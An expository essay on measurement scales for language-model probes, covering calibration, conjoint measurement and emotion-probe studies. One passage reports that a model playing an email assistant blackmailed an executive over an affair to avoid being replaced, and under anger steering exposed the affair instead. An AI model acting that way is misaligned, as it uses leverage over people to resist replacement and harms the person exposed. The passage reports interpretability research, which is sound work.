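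William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. In his second version, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat that a perfect engine working between them takes in to the heat it gives out, $T_1/T_2 = Q_1/Q_2$. Nobody can build a perfect engine, but Thomson argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show these temperatures exactly if Julius Mayer's hypothesis was true. Mayer's hypothesis was roughly that all the work spent compressing a gas turns into heat. According to the NYU notes, Thomson and James Joule then tested it by experiment.

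A probe with a good AUROC is like a thermoscope. We can use the average scores of its two training classes as fixed points and label them 0 and 100. What a score of 50 means then depends on the probe, just as a reading of 50 on an early thermometer depended on the liquid inside it.

De Luc's method is less useful for probes than it looks. If we average a positive and a negative activation, every linear probe scores the average halfway between the two, so the result doesn't test the scale. Mixing the texts would test it, but a review with five kind sentences and five hostile ones is halfway between kind and hostile only if every sentence counts equally. Dalton and Haüy disputed the same sort of assumption.

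Regnault's test also works well for probes. We can train several in the same way on different samples of text, match their scores at two anchors, and check whether their other scores agree. The evaluation-awareness directions that Noël fitted to different wordings would probably fail this test, because they differed so much. But probes, like air thermometers, can agree because they share the same error. Probes trained on reviews in which good food and good service go together may agree closely because their scores all include the same amount of food sentiment.

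We mostly can't take Thomson's step, because no theory relates the amount of service sentiment in a review to anything else we can measure. The base-rate experiment comes closest, since we can calculate from probability theory how far log-odds should move. The models' preferences moved too little in some cases and too much in others, so we can't read them as log-odds without correction.

### Why a raw score has no natural unit

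A regression probe trained on years or star ratings returns its score in those units. Other probes return scores whose size depends on how the researcher trained the probe.

Suppose a logistic probe has one weight $w$ and two training examples, a positive one at 1 and a negative one at −1. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ added to the total loss, the best weight is 1 if $\lambda$ is 0.54 and 4 if $\lambda$ is 0.009. Every score is four times as large in the second case, although the activations are the same. Scores also depend on how well separated the classes are. If the classes follow bell curves centred on 1 and −1, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-odds at a point $x$ are $2x/\sigma^2$. An activation at 1 then scores 2 when $\sigma$ is 1, and 8 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. A researcher who trains on better-separated examples will therefore get larger scores for the same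 inputs.

Distances between activations may seem to be a more objective unit, but they also depend partly on arbitrary choices. Multiply every activation by an invertible matrix $A$, and every probe direction by the inverse transpose of $A$. Then

$$(A^{-\top} w) \cdot (A h) = w^{\top} A^{-1} A\, h = w \cdot h,$$

so no score changes, though the distances do. In the restaurant example, suppose $A$ triples the second number of each activation and leaves the first alone. The negative review C was closest to the other negative review, D, at a distance of 2. Now C is 6 from D but only 3.6 from the positive review A.

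Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give identical output scores to every input, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, or an affine one if the readout includes constants. The proof assumes that the activations fill the whole space and that the readout doesn't ignore any direction. Because these maps can change distances, even a model's outputs on every input don't determine the distances between its final activations.

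Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should be able to read the same things before and after any such change of coordinates. They show that the only families with this property and a limited number of adjustable weights are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes have degree one. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe uses squared distances, which have degree two, and its matrix $B$ can absorb the change of coordinates. Probes restricted to a few individual entries of the activation do not qualify, because a single entry in one set of coordinates can be a mixture of many in another.

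This result is about the scores a family of probes can express, not the scores a training method will find. If we triple the second number and recompute the difference of means, the direction becomes (3, 3), and the scores of A, B, C and D change from 1, 9, −4 and −6 to −3, 21, 0 and −18, so the negative review C now outranks the positive review A. Least squares without a penalty would give the same predictions as before, but ridge regression would not, because its penalty treats large and small coordinates differently. Putting each entry on a common scale first, as Klein did, prevents this problem but not those caused by matrices that mix the entries.

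Changing the weights can compensate for far fewer transformations of the activations inside the network than at the last layer. Many current models divide each activation by its overall size before a module reads it. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others would change these sizes by different factors for different inputs, and no fixed change to the weights could undo that. Rotations and multiplying everything by one constant are still possible. Because residual connections add every module's output to the same running sum, the same transformation also has to apply at every layer.

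Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between two distances. In models of this kind, it is therefore a fact about the network that one pair of activations in the residual stream is twice as far apart as another. The architecture doesn't determine whether the first pair also differs twice as much in sentiment.

### Calibration against known values

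The simplest remedy is to test the probe on inputs for which we know the amount. Suppose a probe for the number of separate complaints in a customer's message gives the following average scores.

| Complaints | Probe score | Estimate from a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.3 |

The number of complaints doubles when this score doubles from 1 to 2, but quadruples when the score doubles from 2 to 4. Linear calibration fits the best straight line, which has an $R^2$ of 0.82 here but predicts a negative number of complaints for a contented customer. Monotone calibration assumes only that more complaints give a higher score. In its simplest form, it joins the known points with straight segments. With noisy data, researchers often use isotonic regression, which fits the data as closely as possible with values that never decrease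 as the score rises.

To choose between the segments and the line, we need to test them on complaint counts that we left out of the fitting. Suppose messages with three complaints score 2.6 on average, and messages with six score 3.5. The segments give estimates of 3.2 and 6.0, and the line gives 4.2 and 5.5, so the segments are closer in both cases. If we tested only on new messages with the fitted counts of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, we would not learn how well either method works between those counts.

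Monotone calibration needs more known values than a straight-line fit, and it can't give an estimate outside their range, only a bound. For a score of 6, the straight line predicts about 9 complaints, but the true figure would be 32 if the score keeps rising by 1 each time the number of complaints doubles. With monotone calibration, we can conclude only that there are probably more than 8.

Calibrating the probe against the number of complaints puts its estimates on a ratio scale, because counts have a ratio scale. This doesn't provide a scale for the customer's annoyance, which may not be proportional to the number of complaints.

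If the only labels are yes or no, calibration turns a probe's score into a probability. Probabilities have a natural zero and unit, but they measure how likely a yes is, not how much of the quantity is present. "The service was perfectly fine" and "The best service of my life" may both have a 99 per cent probability of being positive. A rise from 40 to 80 per cent means that a positive opinion has become twice as likely, not that the customer is twice as pleased.

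### Testing for equal steps through order

Some members of the British Association's committee thought that measurement required a way of physically adding quantities, such as laying rods end to end. Nobody can do this with sensations. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced conjoint measurement, a theory showing that physical addition isn't always necessary, because researchers can tell from the order of combined effects whether two factors combine additively.

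Suppose we write nine reviews, one for each combination of three levels of service and three levels of food, and rank them by their scores on a probe for overall satisfaction, with 9 as the highest rank.

| | Food poor | Food fair | Food good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service poor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Service fair | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Service good | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Better service always raises the score, whatever the food is like, and better food always raises it too. Now suppose that the score, perhaps after some increasing transformation, is a contribution from service plus a contribution from food. Write $f_1, f_2, f_3$ for the contributions of poor, fair and good service, and $g_1, g_2, g_3$ for those of the food. Fair service with poor food outranks poor service with fair food, and good service with fair food outranks fair service with good food. Hence

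$$f_2 + g_1 > f_1 + g_2 \quad\text{and}\quad f_3 + g_2 > f_2 + g_3.$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the common terms gives $f_3 + g_1 > f_1 + g_3$. Good service with poor food should therefore rank higher than poor service with good food. In the table it ranks lower (5 versus 6), so no increasing transformation can make these scores additive.

If scores pass all such tests on a fine enough grid, and some technical conditions hold, a transformation exists that makes them additive, and it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. This gives an interval scale derived from order alone, without assuming that any two steps are equal. With only three levels of each factor, though, scores can easily pass by chance, and random noise can make a truly additive score fail.

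To test a probe this way, we have to vary the factors in the text. If we instead add two vectors to an activation, a linear probe's score changes by the sum of their separate effects in any model, so the probe would pass regardless. Passing also doesn't show what the scale measures. The contaminated service score $T + 0.5N$ is additive in service and food, so it would pass every test of this kind.

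### Floors and ceilings

Researchers also make claims about size on the basis of a probe's accuracy or $R^2$. If $R^2$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, it is natural to say that the model represents the property twice as well. *How High Is 0.6?* argues that such figures need two reference points. The floor is what one can predict from some simple part of the input without the model, and the ceiling is what one could predict from the whole input. The paper rescales the probe's $R^2$ to the range between them:

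$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The main test used small transformers that had to combine the results of several studies without knowing how much the studies' true effects varied. A probe on the largest model's activations predicted an important intermediate quantity with an $R^2$ of 0.64 on data like the model's training data and 0.40 on data of another kind. The second kind of data contained less information about the quantity, which lowered the ceiling on $R^2$ from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the range between floor and ceiling on the first kind of data and 0.82 on the second, so the lower $R^2$ need not mean a worse representation.

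For Gurnee and Tegmark's probes of language models, the floor came from a classifier given only short letter sequences from place names. It predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an $R^2$ of 0.61, and the probes recovered well over half of the range between that floor and 1. For New York City, the floor was 0.33, about as high as the probes' best score there.

The rescaled figure has a meaningful zero and a meaningful maximum, so it supports comparisons that a raw $R^2$ doesn't. But it depends on which simple inputs the researcher chose for the floor, and underestimating the ceiling makes the probe look better. It also describes how well a probe reads a property over a whole dataset, so we can't infer from a value of 0.8 how much of the property any one input has.

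### Declared units and resolution

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) proposes that a reading of a model's neurons should count as a measurement only if it comes with a description of the inputs, a unit, and evidence that the result comes from the model. To compare stages of training, researchers would also have to report the smallest change they can detect. Wilam applies this standard to OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model, by reading 147,456 neurons directly, instead of training a probe, and measuring how they respond to parts of the Python language such as the "for" loop.

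For each part of the language, Wilam generated programs that use the word in its proper role and others that contain it elsewhere, such as in a comment. A neuron's response is the difference between its average activations on the two sets. Dividing this by the neuron's usual variation on ordinary code puts all neurons on a common scale. Wilam then generated the programs again and used the disagreement between the two results as a unit of noise, much as Regnault compared two thermometers of the same type. Results from stages of training 1,000 steps apart almost always differed by more than one unit. But changing the mix of surrounding code typically moved a result by 2.3 units, so comparisons are safe only when the mix stays the same.

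The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion about growth. During training, the standardised response rose for 144 of 169 parts of the language, while the raw response fell for 148. Both are possible because the neurons' usual variation shrank. Wilam recommends raw units for comparing sizes, since a standardised response can change when either the raw response or the neurons' usual variation changes.

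Raw units have a similar weakness. If a neuron's activation halves while the weights that carry it onwards double, its effect on the rest of the network stays the same. Another of Wilam's experiments measured that effect more directly by deleting the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most strongly. In places where grammar determines the next word, this made the model's predictions worse than deleting the same number at random did. The median difference in loss, over 16 parts of the language, grew from 0.06 early in training to 0.40 at the end. The raw response mostly shrank over the same period, so it was a poor guide to how much the model depended on these neurons.

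The accuracy of ordinary probes could not have shown these changes. Linear probes already distinguished the two sets of programs with a median accuracy of 99.8 per cent at the first stage of training that Wilam examined, and this rose only to 99.9 per cent by the end.

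## Emotion and other internal states, where no outside value exists

Nobody can look up how afraid a language model is, and it isn't clear that the question has an answer. A researcher who builds a probe for fear therefore has no true values to calibrate it against. The researcher can only check whether the probe's score rises in situations that would frighten a person, predicts the model's choices, and matches what the model writes about itself.

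The most extensive study of this kind is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which built probes for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### From stories to directions

They first had the model write short stories about a character who feels a given emotion, with instructions never to use the word itself or a direct synonym. With 12 stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, this makes 205,200 stories. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. For each emotion they took the average over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Finally, they removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough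 of them to cover half of that variation. In symbols,

$$v_e = (I - P)(\bar h_e - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, $\bar h$ is the average over all 171 emotions, and $P$ projects onto the directions from the neutral dialogues. The probe score is the projection of an activation on $v_e$.

The subtraction makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, so the 171 products $h \cdot v_e$ for any activation $h$ also add up to zero. If a text raises the scores for "afraid", "tense" and "worried", some other scores have to fall, even if the text contains no less of the emotions they measure. The zero point of each score depends on which other words are on the list, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the emotion is absent, and ratios between scores are meaningless.

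### One number in a fixed sentence

A probe trained on stories might respond to sad or frightening words rather than to what a text means. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sentences and varied only a number in each, such as the amount of Tylenol a user reports taking for back pain. They read the probe's scores at the colon just before the model's reply.

In a similar message that was examined in more detail, a cheerful user has taken either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. The user feels great and asks for help getting more. The two versions showed no clear systematic difference in early layers. In late layers, the "terrified" score was higher for 8,000 mg, most clearly at the colon before the reply.

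The dose is the closest thing the study has to an outside value for fear. We can reasonably assume that a larger overdose is more frightening, but that gives us only an order, not how much more frightening one dose is than another. Going from 500 to 1,000 mg is no cause for alarm, whereas going from 4,000 to 8,000 mg is, so a good fear score shouldn't rise evenly with the dose, though nobody knows what curve it should follow.

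The order also applies only among versions of the same sentence with different numbers. If a message about an overdose scored higher than one about a burglar at the door, the difference might come from the fear or from the wording, and the test can't separate them. Even within one sentence, a probe's score might rise with any number, whether or not the number is frightening. Including sentences in which a larger number is good news, such as months of savings left, guards against that.

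### Preferences in Elo points

The next experiments relate the scores to the model's choices, much as Kaiser and Oswald related satisfaction ratings to people leaving their jobs. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, including formatting data into tables and helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between two of them for all 4,032 ordered pairs. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating chess players have. On the usual Elo scale, the probability of choosing an activity rated $d$ points above its rival is

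$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

If the choices fit this formula, differences in Elo have a definite meaning, so preferences are on an interval scale. This does not imply that the emotion scores are also on an interval scale.

Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and read the probes on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score correlated with Elo at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.71 would put about a quarter of all pairs of activities in the wrong order. The "blissful" score is therefore a fair guide to what the model will choose. Whether it measures bliss is less clear, because positive emotions have similar vectors and a score for general pleasantness might correlate with Elo equally well. The list also includes unsafe activities that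 developers train models to avoid, so a probe that only distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones would correlate with preference too.

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers steered the model on the words for half of the activities, at a strength of half the typical length of an activation. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. By the formula above, an activity previously chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" steering and 15 per cent with "hostile" steering. Across all 35 emotions tested, the more strongly an emotion's score had correlated with preference, the more its vector changed preference, with a correlation of 0.85.

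| Result | What it compares | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dose test | two versions of one sentence | the more alarming version scores higher |
| 0.71 and −0.74 | 64 activities | the score roughly predicts the order of preferences |
| +212 and −303 Elo | steered and unsteered activities | the vector moves preferences in the expected direction |
| 0.85 | 35 emotions | emotions that predict preference better also affect it more |

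Only the dose test directly measures whether more of an emotion concept gives a higher score, and it supports an ordinal claim within a sentence. The correlations with Elo support an ordinal claim about preferences. The steering effects come in a meaningful unit, but it is a unit of preference, and with only one steering strength they don't show how much each further unit of "blissful" would add. Each point behind the 0.85 figure is a whole emotion, so the figure doesn't show whether the step from 2 to 4 on the "blissful" score equals the step from 4 to 6, even though Sofroniew and colleagues describe the effects as proportional to the correlations.

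Other experiments in the study used several steering strengths. In one, an earlier snapshot of the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered it to 0. Equal steps in steering thus raised the blackmail rate by 50 percentage points and lowered it by 22, although it could not have fallen further because 22 per cent was the starting rate.

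With the "angry" vector, the rate of blackmail did not preserve even the order of the steering strengths. It peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and fell beyond that, because a model steered strongly towards anger tended to expose the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage. Nobody could use the rate of blackmail to calibrate an anger score, since weak and strong steering can produce the same rate.

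### Whose emotion the score follows

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as tracking whichever emotion concept is relevant at a given point in the text, especially for predicting the next words. They did not find that the vectors persistently track the emotional state of any one character, including the assistant the model plays. In the message about 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the user is delighted, so the raised "terrified" score on the user's words reflects the danger rather than the user's mood.

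The researchers also wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotional tone from the message, such as one from someone who is ignoring chest pains. Scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores at the colon before the reply. The scores at the colon predicted those in the reply, with a correlation of 0.87.

A lasting emotional state might still exist somewhere else in the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters express, hide or don't mention what they feel. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, against 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learnt peculiarities of the training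 dialogues. They suggest that any lasting state may be nonlinear, or that the model may look up the emotion from earlier text when needed.

The mean "desperate" score over a conversation combines the desperation of the user, the assistant and anyone they discuss, so it doesn't measure how desperate the assistant was. The study's coloured transcripts each have their own colour scale, so the same shade of red can stand for different scores in two transcripts.

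Sofroniew and colleagues also found that training the model as an assistant raised its scores for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered its scores for others such as "playful". They used the same vectors before and after this training and assumed that the vectors had kept their meaning, which they support with other evidence that representations stay stable during the training. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that emotion concepts cause, and stress that these don't imply any subjective experience.

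### Replications in open models

Few researchers outside Anthropic can read Claude's activations, so others have to repeat the work on models with public weights. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the published procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model not trained as an assistant. Anthropic hadn't released the original stories, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, so Hollowell had the same model write a new set of 205,200.

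Hollowell's replication examines how the emotion vectors are arranged relative to one another. In Claude, the direction along which the vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, across the 45 emotions that had ratings. The second direction correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or how intense or energetic an emotion is. In Gemma, Hollowell found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67. The pleasantness result held at different layers and with smaller sets of emotions, but the arousal result appeared only in late layers with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

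Much of this arrangement was already in the fixed vectors Gemma starts with for each token, which had a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and treat the arrangement as a sanity check rather than a discovery. The starting vectors had a correlation of only 0.18 with arousal, so most of the arousal correlation came from the later layers.

An arrangement of 171 vectors also doesn't show whether any one of them gives higher scores to more intense cases, because it compares the emotions with each other, as Cowley and colleagues compared water words and temperatures. Hollowell looked at where the scores peak in ordinary text and found that at least 52 per cent of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept. Even in documents that contained the emotion's own word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. A peak score at a single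 token is therefore a poor measure of intensity, although the surrounding passage may well be emotional.

Hollowell ran no steering experiments, so the effects on preferences and blackmail remain untested in that model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) did steer smaller open models, and reports that emotion steering in Alibaba's Qwen models also activated Chinese-language tokens. Hollowell also cites Jeong's finding that differences in implementation can reduce the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03. If two research groups' probes for the same emotion can agree so little, an emotion label is weak evidence of what a probe measures.

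### Asking the model for a number

Psychologists usually measure happiness by asking people to rate it. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to rate its own states and compared the ratings with probe scores. The probes covered four pairs of concepts: sad and happy, bored and interested, distracted and focused, and impulsive and planning. For each pair, the model answered neutral questions under two opposing instructions, and the probe's direction was the difference between the average activations under each.

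The model then held 40 conversations of ten turns each with a simulated user, on everyday topics such as meal planning. After every turn, Martorell asked it in a separate copy of the conversation to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. The model gave nearly the same digit every time. Martorell therefore used the probabilities of all ten digits and computed the expected rating,

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i).$$

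If the model gives 7 a probability of 60 per cent, its most likely answer is 7 whether the remaining 40 per cent goes to 6 or to 8, but the expected rating is 6.6 in the first case and 7.4 in the second. The expected rating therefore captures more detail, but calculating it assumes that the digits are equally spaced.

Martorell read the probes on the model's previous reply, before the rating question, so that the question couldn't influence the scores. Across the 400 ratings of each concept, the Spearman correlation between probe score and expected rating was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions reached at most 0.17. Drift in both measures over a conversation could produce such correlations, so Martorell also compared the 40 conversations at each turn separately. At the first turn, the correlations were 0.52 to 0.65 for interest,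 happiness and impulsivity, but 0.26 and not statistically significant for focus.

Random directions are a weak baseline. A happiness rating could track the happiness probe better than it tracks random directions just because both reflect the general pleasantness of the conversation, which the interest probe might also reflect. Discriminant evidence would require the happiness rating to track the happiness probe more closely than it tracks the other three probes. Martorell acknowledges that a probe may mix an emotion concept with related properties such as persona or style.

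The results were less even in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rose to 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest, but it was close to zero for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. Martorell had developed the probes on the 3B model, so the same training texts may have suited the others less well. For happiness, the only concept tested outside the Llama family, the correlation was 0.28 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.49 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Yet in Qwen, the best-fitting curve that never decreases explained 76 per cent of the variance in the ratings. The two Qwen figures are compatible if a few extreme cases account for most of the variance, and the probe picks these out but does not rank the rest reliably.

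Steering the 3B model along each direction moved its ratings the expected way. Over the full range, the ratings moved by 1.5 to 3.2 points for happiness, interest and focus, and by less for impulsivity. Because the conversations stayed the same, Martorell takes this as evidence that the ratings depend on the model's state and not only on the text. Martorell concludes that numeric self-report is a viable complement to probes.

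But steering supports self-report less than it seems to. The directions came from text that the model wrote when told to be happy or sad. Adding the happiness direction makes happy text more likely, and a high happiness rating is itself happy text. The rating could therefore rise without the model using its internal state to produce it, and even if its ordinary ratings don't depend on small variations in that state between conversations. Focus, for example, had the weakest correlation between score and rating but responded most to steering.

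Martorell also steered along one direction while measuring another concept. The share of variance in the happiness ratings that the happiness score explained rose from 0.30 under the strongest steering away from focus to 0.76 under the strongest steering towards it. Both the scores and the ratings also varied more under steering towards focus, which could explain the rise, since two noisy measures of the same thing usually agree better when that thing varies more. Martorell likewise suggests that the internal signal became richer, which would make the state easier to report without improving the model's ability to report it.

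### Two instruments and no standard

A probe and a self-report can disagree. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's self-reported happiness rose slowly over the conversations while the probe scores stayed flat. The probe may have missed part of the state, as Martorell suggests, or the ratings may have risen because conversations tend to become friendlier. Without an outside value to compare them with, we cannot tell which measure is wrong.

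Selecting probes by whether they influence self-reports, and then counting their agreement with self-reports as support for both, makes the agreement look better than it is. Martorell dropped two of the twelve combinations of Llama models and concepts because steering had moved the rating the wrong way, which suggested a poor probe or a model that couldn't report on that concept. Among the remaining ten, the average share of rating variance that the probe explained rose with model size, from 0.12 to 0.37 to 0.61. With the two dropped combinations included, the averages are 0.09, 0.37 and 0.46, which still rise with model size, but the largest model's average is a quarter lower.

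Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, avoid part of this circle by training probes for truth on questions with known answers. They asked models from three families, with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, whether the models and humans are conscious, have feelings and so on. The models consistently answered no for themselves and yes for humans. Kaiser and Enderby then used the probes to check whether the models internally represented these answers as false.

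The training questions included whether humans can get bruises and whether language models can secrete pheromones. To separate the truth from the model's answer, Kaiser and Enderby also told the models to always answer yes or always answer no. The trained probes gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

This is a sensible method, but it depends on the probe working the same way on questions about consciousness as on questions about bruises, and nobody can check that for the questions about consciousness. As Kaiser and Enderby make clear, it also tests only what the models represent as true. A model that had learnt in training to deny being conscious, and represented that denial as true, would pass even if the denial were false. These probes don't measure amounts of consciousness either. A 10 per cent probability that "yes" is the true answer doesn't mean that the model is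 10 per cent conscious.

### What agreement can add

A little algebra shows why a third source of evidence helps. Write $q$ for the unknown state, $s$ for the probe score and $r$ for the rating. Assume that both depend on $q$ in a straight line and that their errors are independent. Then

$$\text{corr}(s, r) = \text{corr}(s, q) \times \text{corr}(r, q).$$

The correlation between the probe's score and the rating doesn't determine how accurately either one measures the state. If that correlation is 0.36, the score and the rating may each have a correlation of 0.6 with the state, but the probe could also be excellent, at 0.9, and the rating poor, at 0.4, or the reverse.

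Now add a measure of behaviour $b$, such as how often the model continues with an optional task, and suppose that it has a correlation of 0.48 with both the score and the rating. If its errors are independent as well, we can solve for the quality of the probe:

$$\text{corr}(s, q)^2 = \frac{\text{corr}(s, r)\,\text{corr}(s, b)}{\text{corr}(r, b)} = \frac{0.36 \times 0.48}{0.48} = 0.36.$$

The probe therefore has a correlation of 0.6 with the state, although nobody has observed the state. Psychologists have long used this reasoning to assess tests of intelligence and personality.

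The calculation requires the three measures to have nothing in common except $q$, but with language models they nearly always share something else. A friendly conversation may raise the happiness score, the happiness rating and the willingness to continue through its wording alone. The calculation would then measure how well the probe tracks the conversation's tone, and researchers could not tell this from the number. They can reduce this risk by choosing measures that are likely to fail in different ways, or by varying the tone and the supposed state separately. The dose test does something like this when it keeps the user cheerful while making the situation dangerous.

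Even if the correlations above were perfect, they would not determine the zero or unit of $q$, because they would stay the same if we multiplied every value by ten or added a hundred. The rank correlations Martorell used don't determine the spacing between values either.

### Whether to treat the scores as ordinal

There is a reasonable case for using emotion scores to rank texts. The scores depend on a message's meaning as well as its wording, they predict the model's choices reasonably well, and adding the vectors usually changes behaviour in the direction the emotion's name suggests. In the two larger Llama models, the scores for happiness and interest also agree with self-reports. Where the agreement is weak, the problem may lie more in the self-reports than in the probes, because small models are poor at producing numbers. Conversations about meal planning may also vary too little in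 mood for any measure to detect a change. Sofroniew and colleagues propose using the scores as monitors, with a very high "desperate" score prompting closer checks on the model's behaviour. This requires only a threshold, so it can be useful even if the scores put many individual pairs of texts in the wrong order.

The argument against relying on order alone is that scores rank states correctly only while other influences on the score stay fixed, which rarely happens outside an experiment. Martorell found that interest and focus scores tended to rise over ordinary conversations, which may reflect growing interest or only the type of text that comes late in a conversation. The probes' labels may also be wrong. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards impulsivity made it rate itself as less impulsive. A score that correctly ranked texts by general pleasantness would do well in most of these experiments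 whether it was labelled "happy", "blissful" or "interested".

The first case is convincing for controlled comparisons, in which researchers change one feature of a message and read the same model at the same layer and position. In these comparisons, the version with the higher score probably involves more of something close to the named emotion concept. For comparisons between different conversations, the objections seem stronger than the evidence so far. Before relying on them, a researcher would have to show that the ranking stays the same when the topic, format and speaker change.
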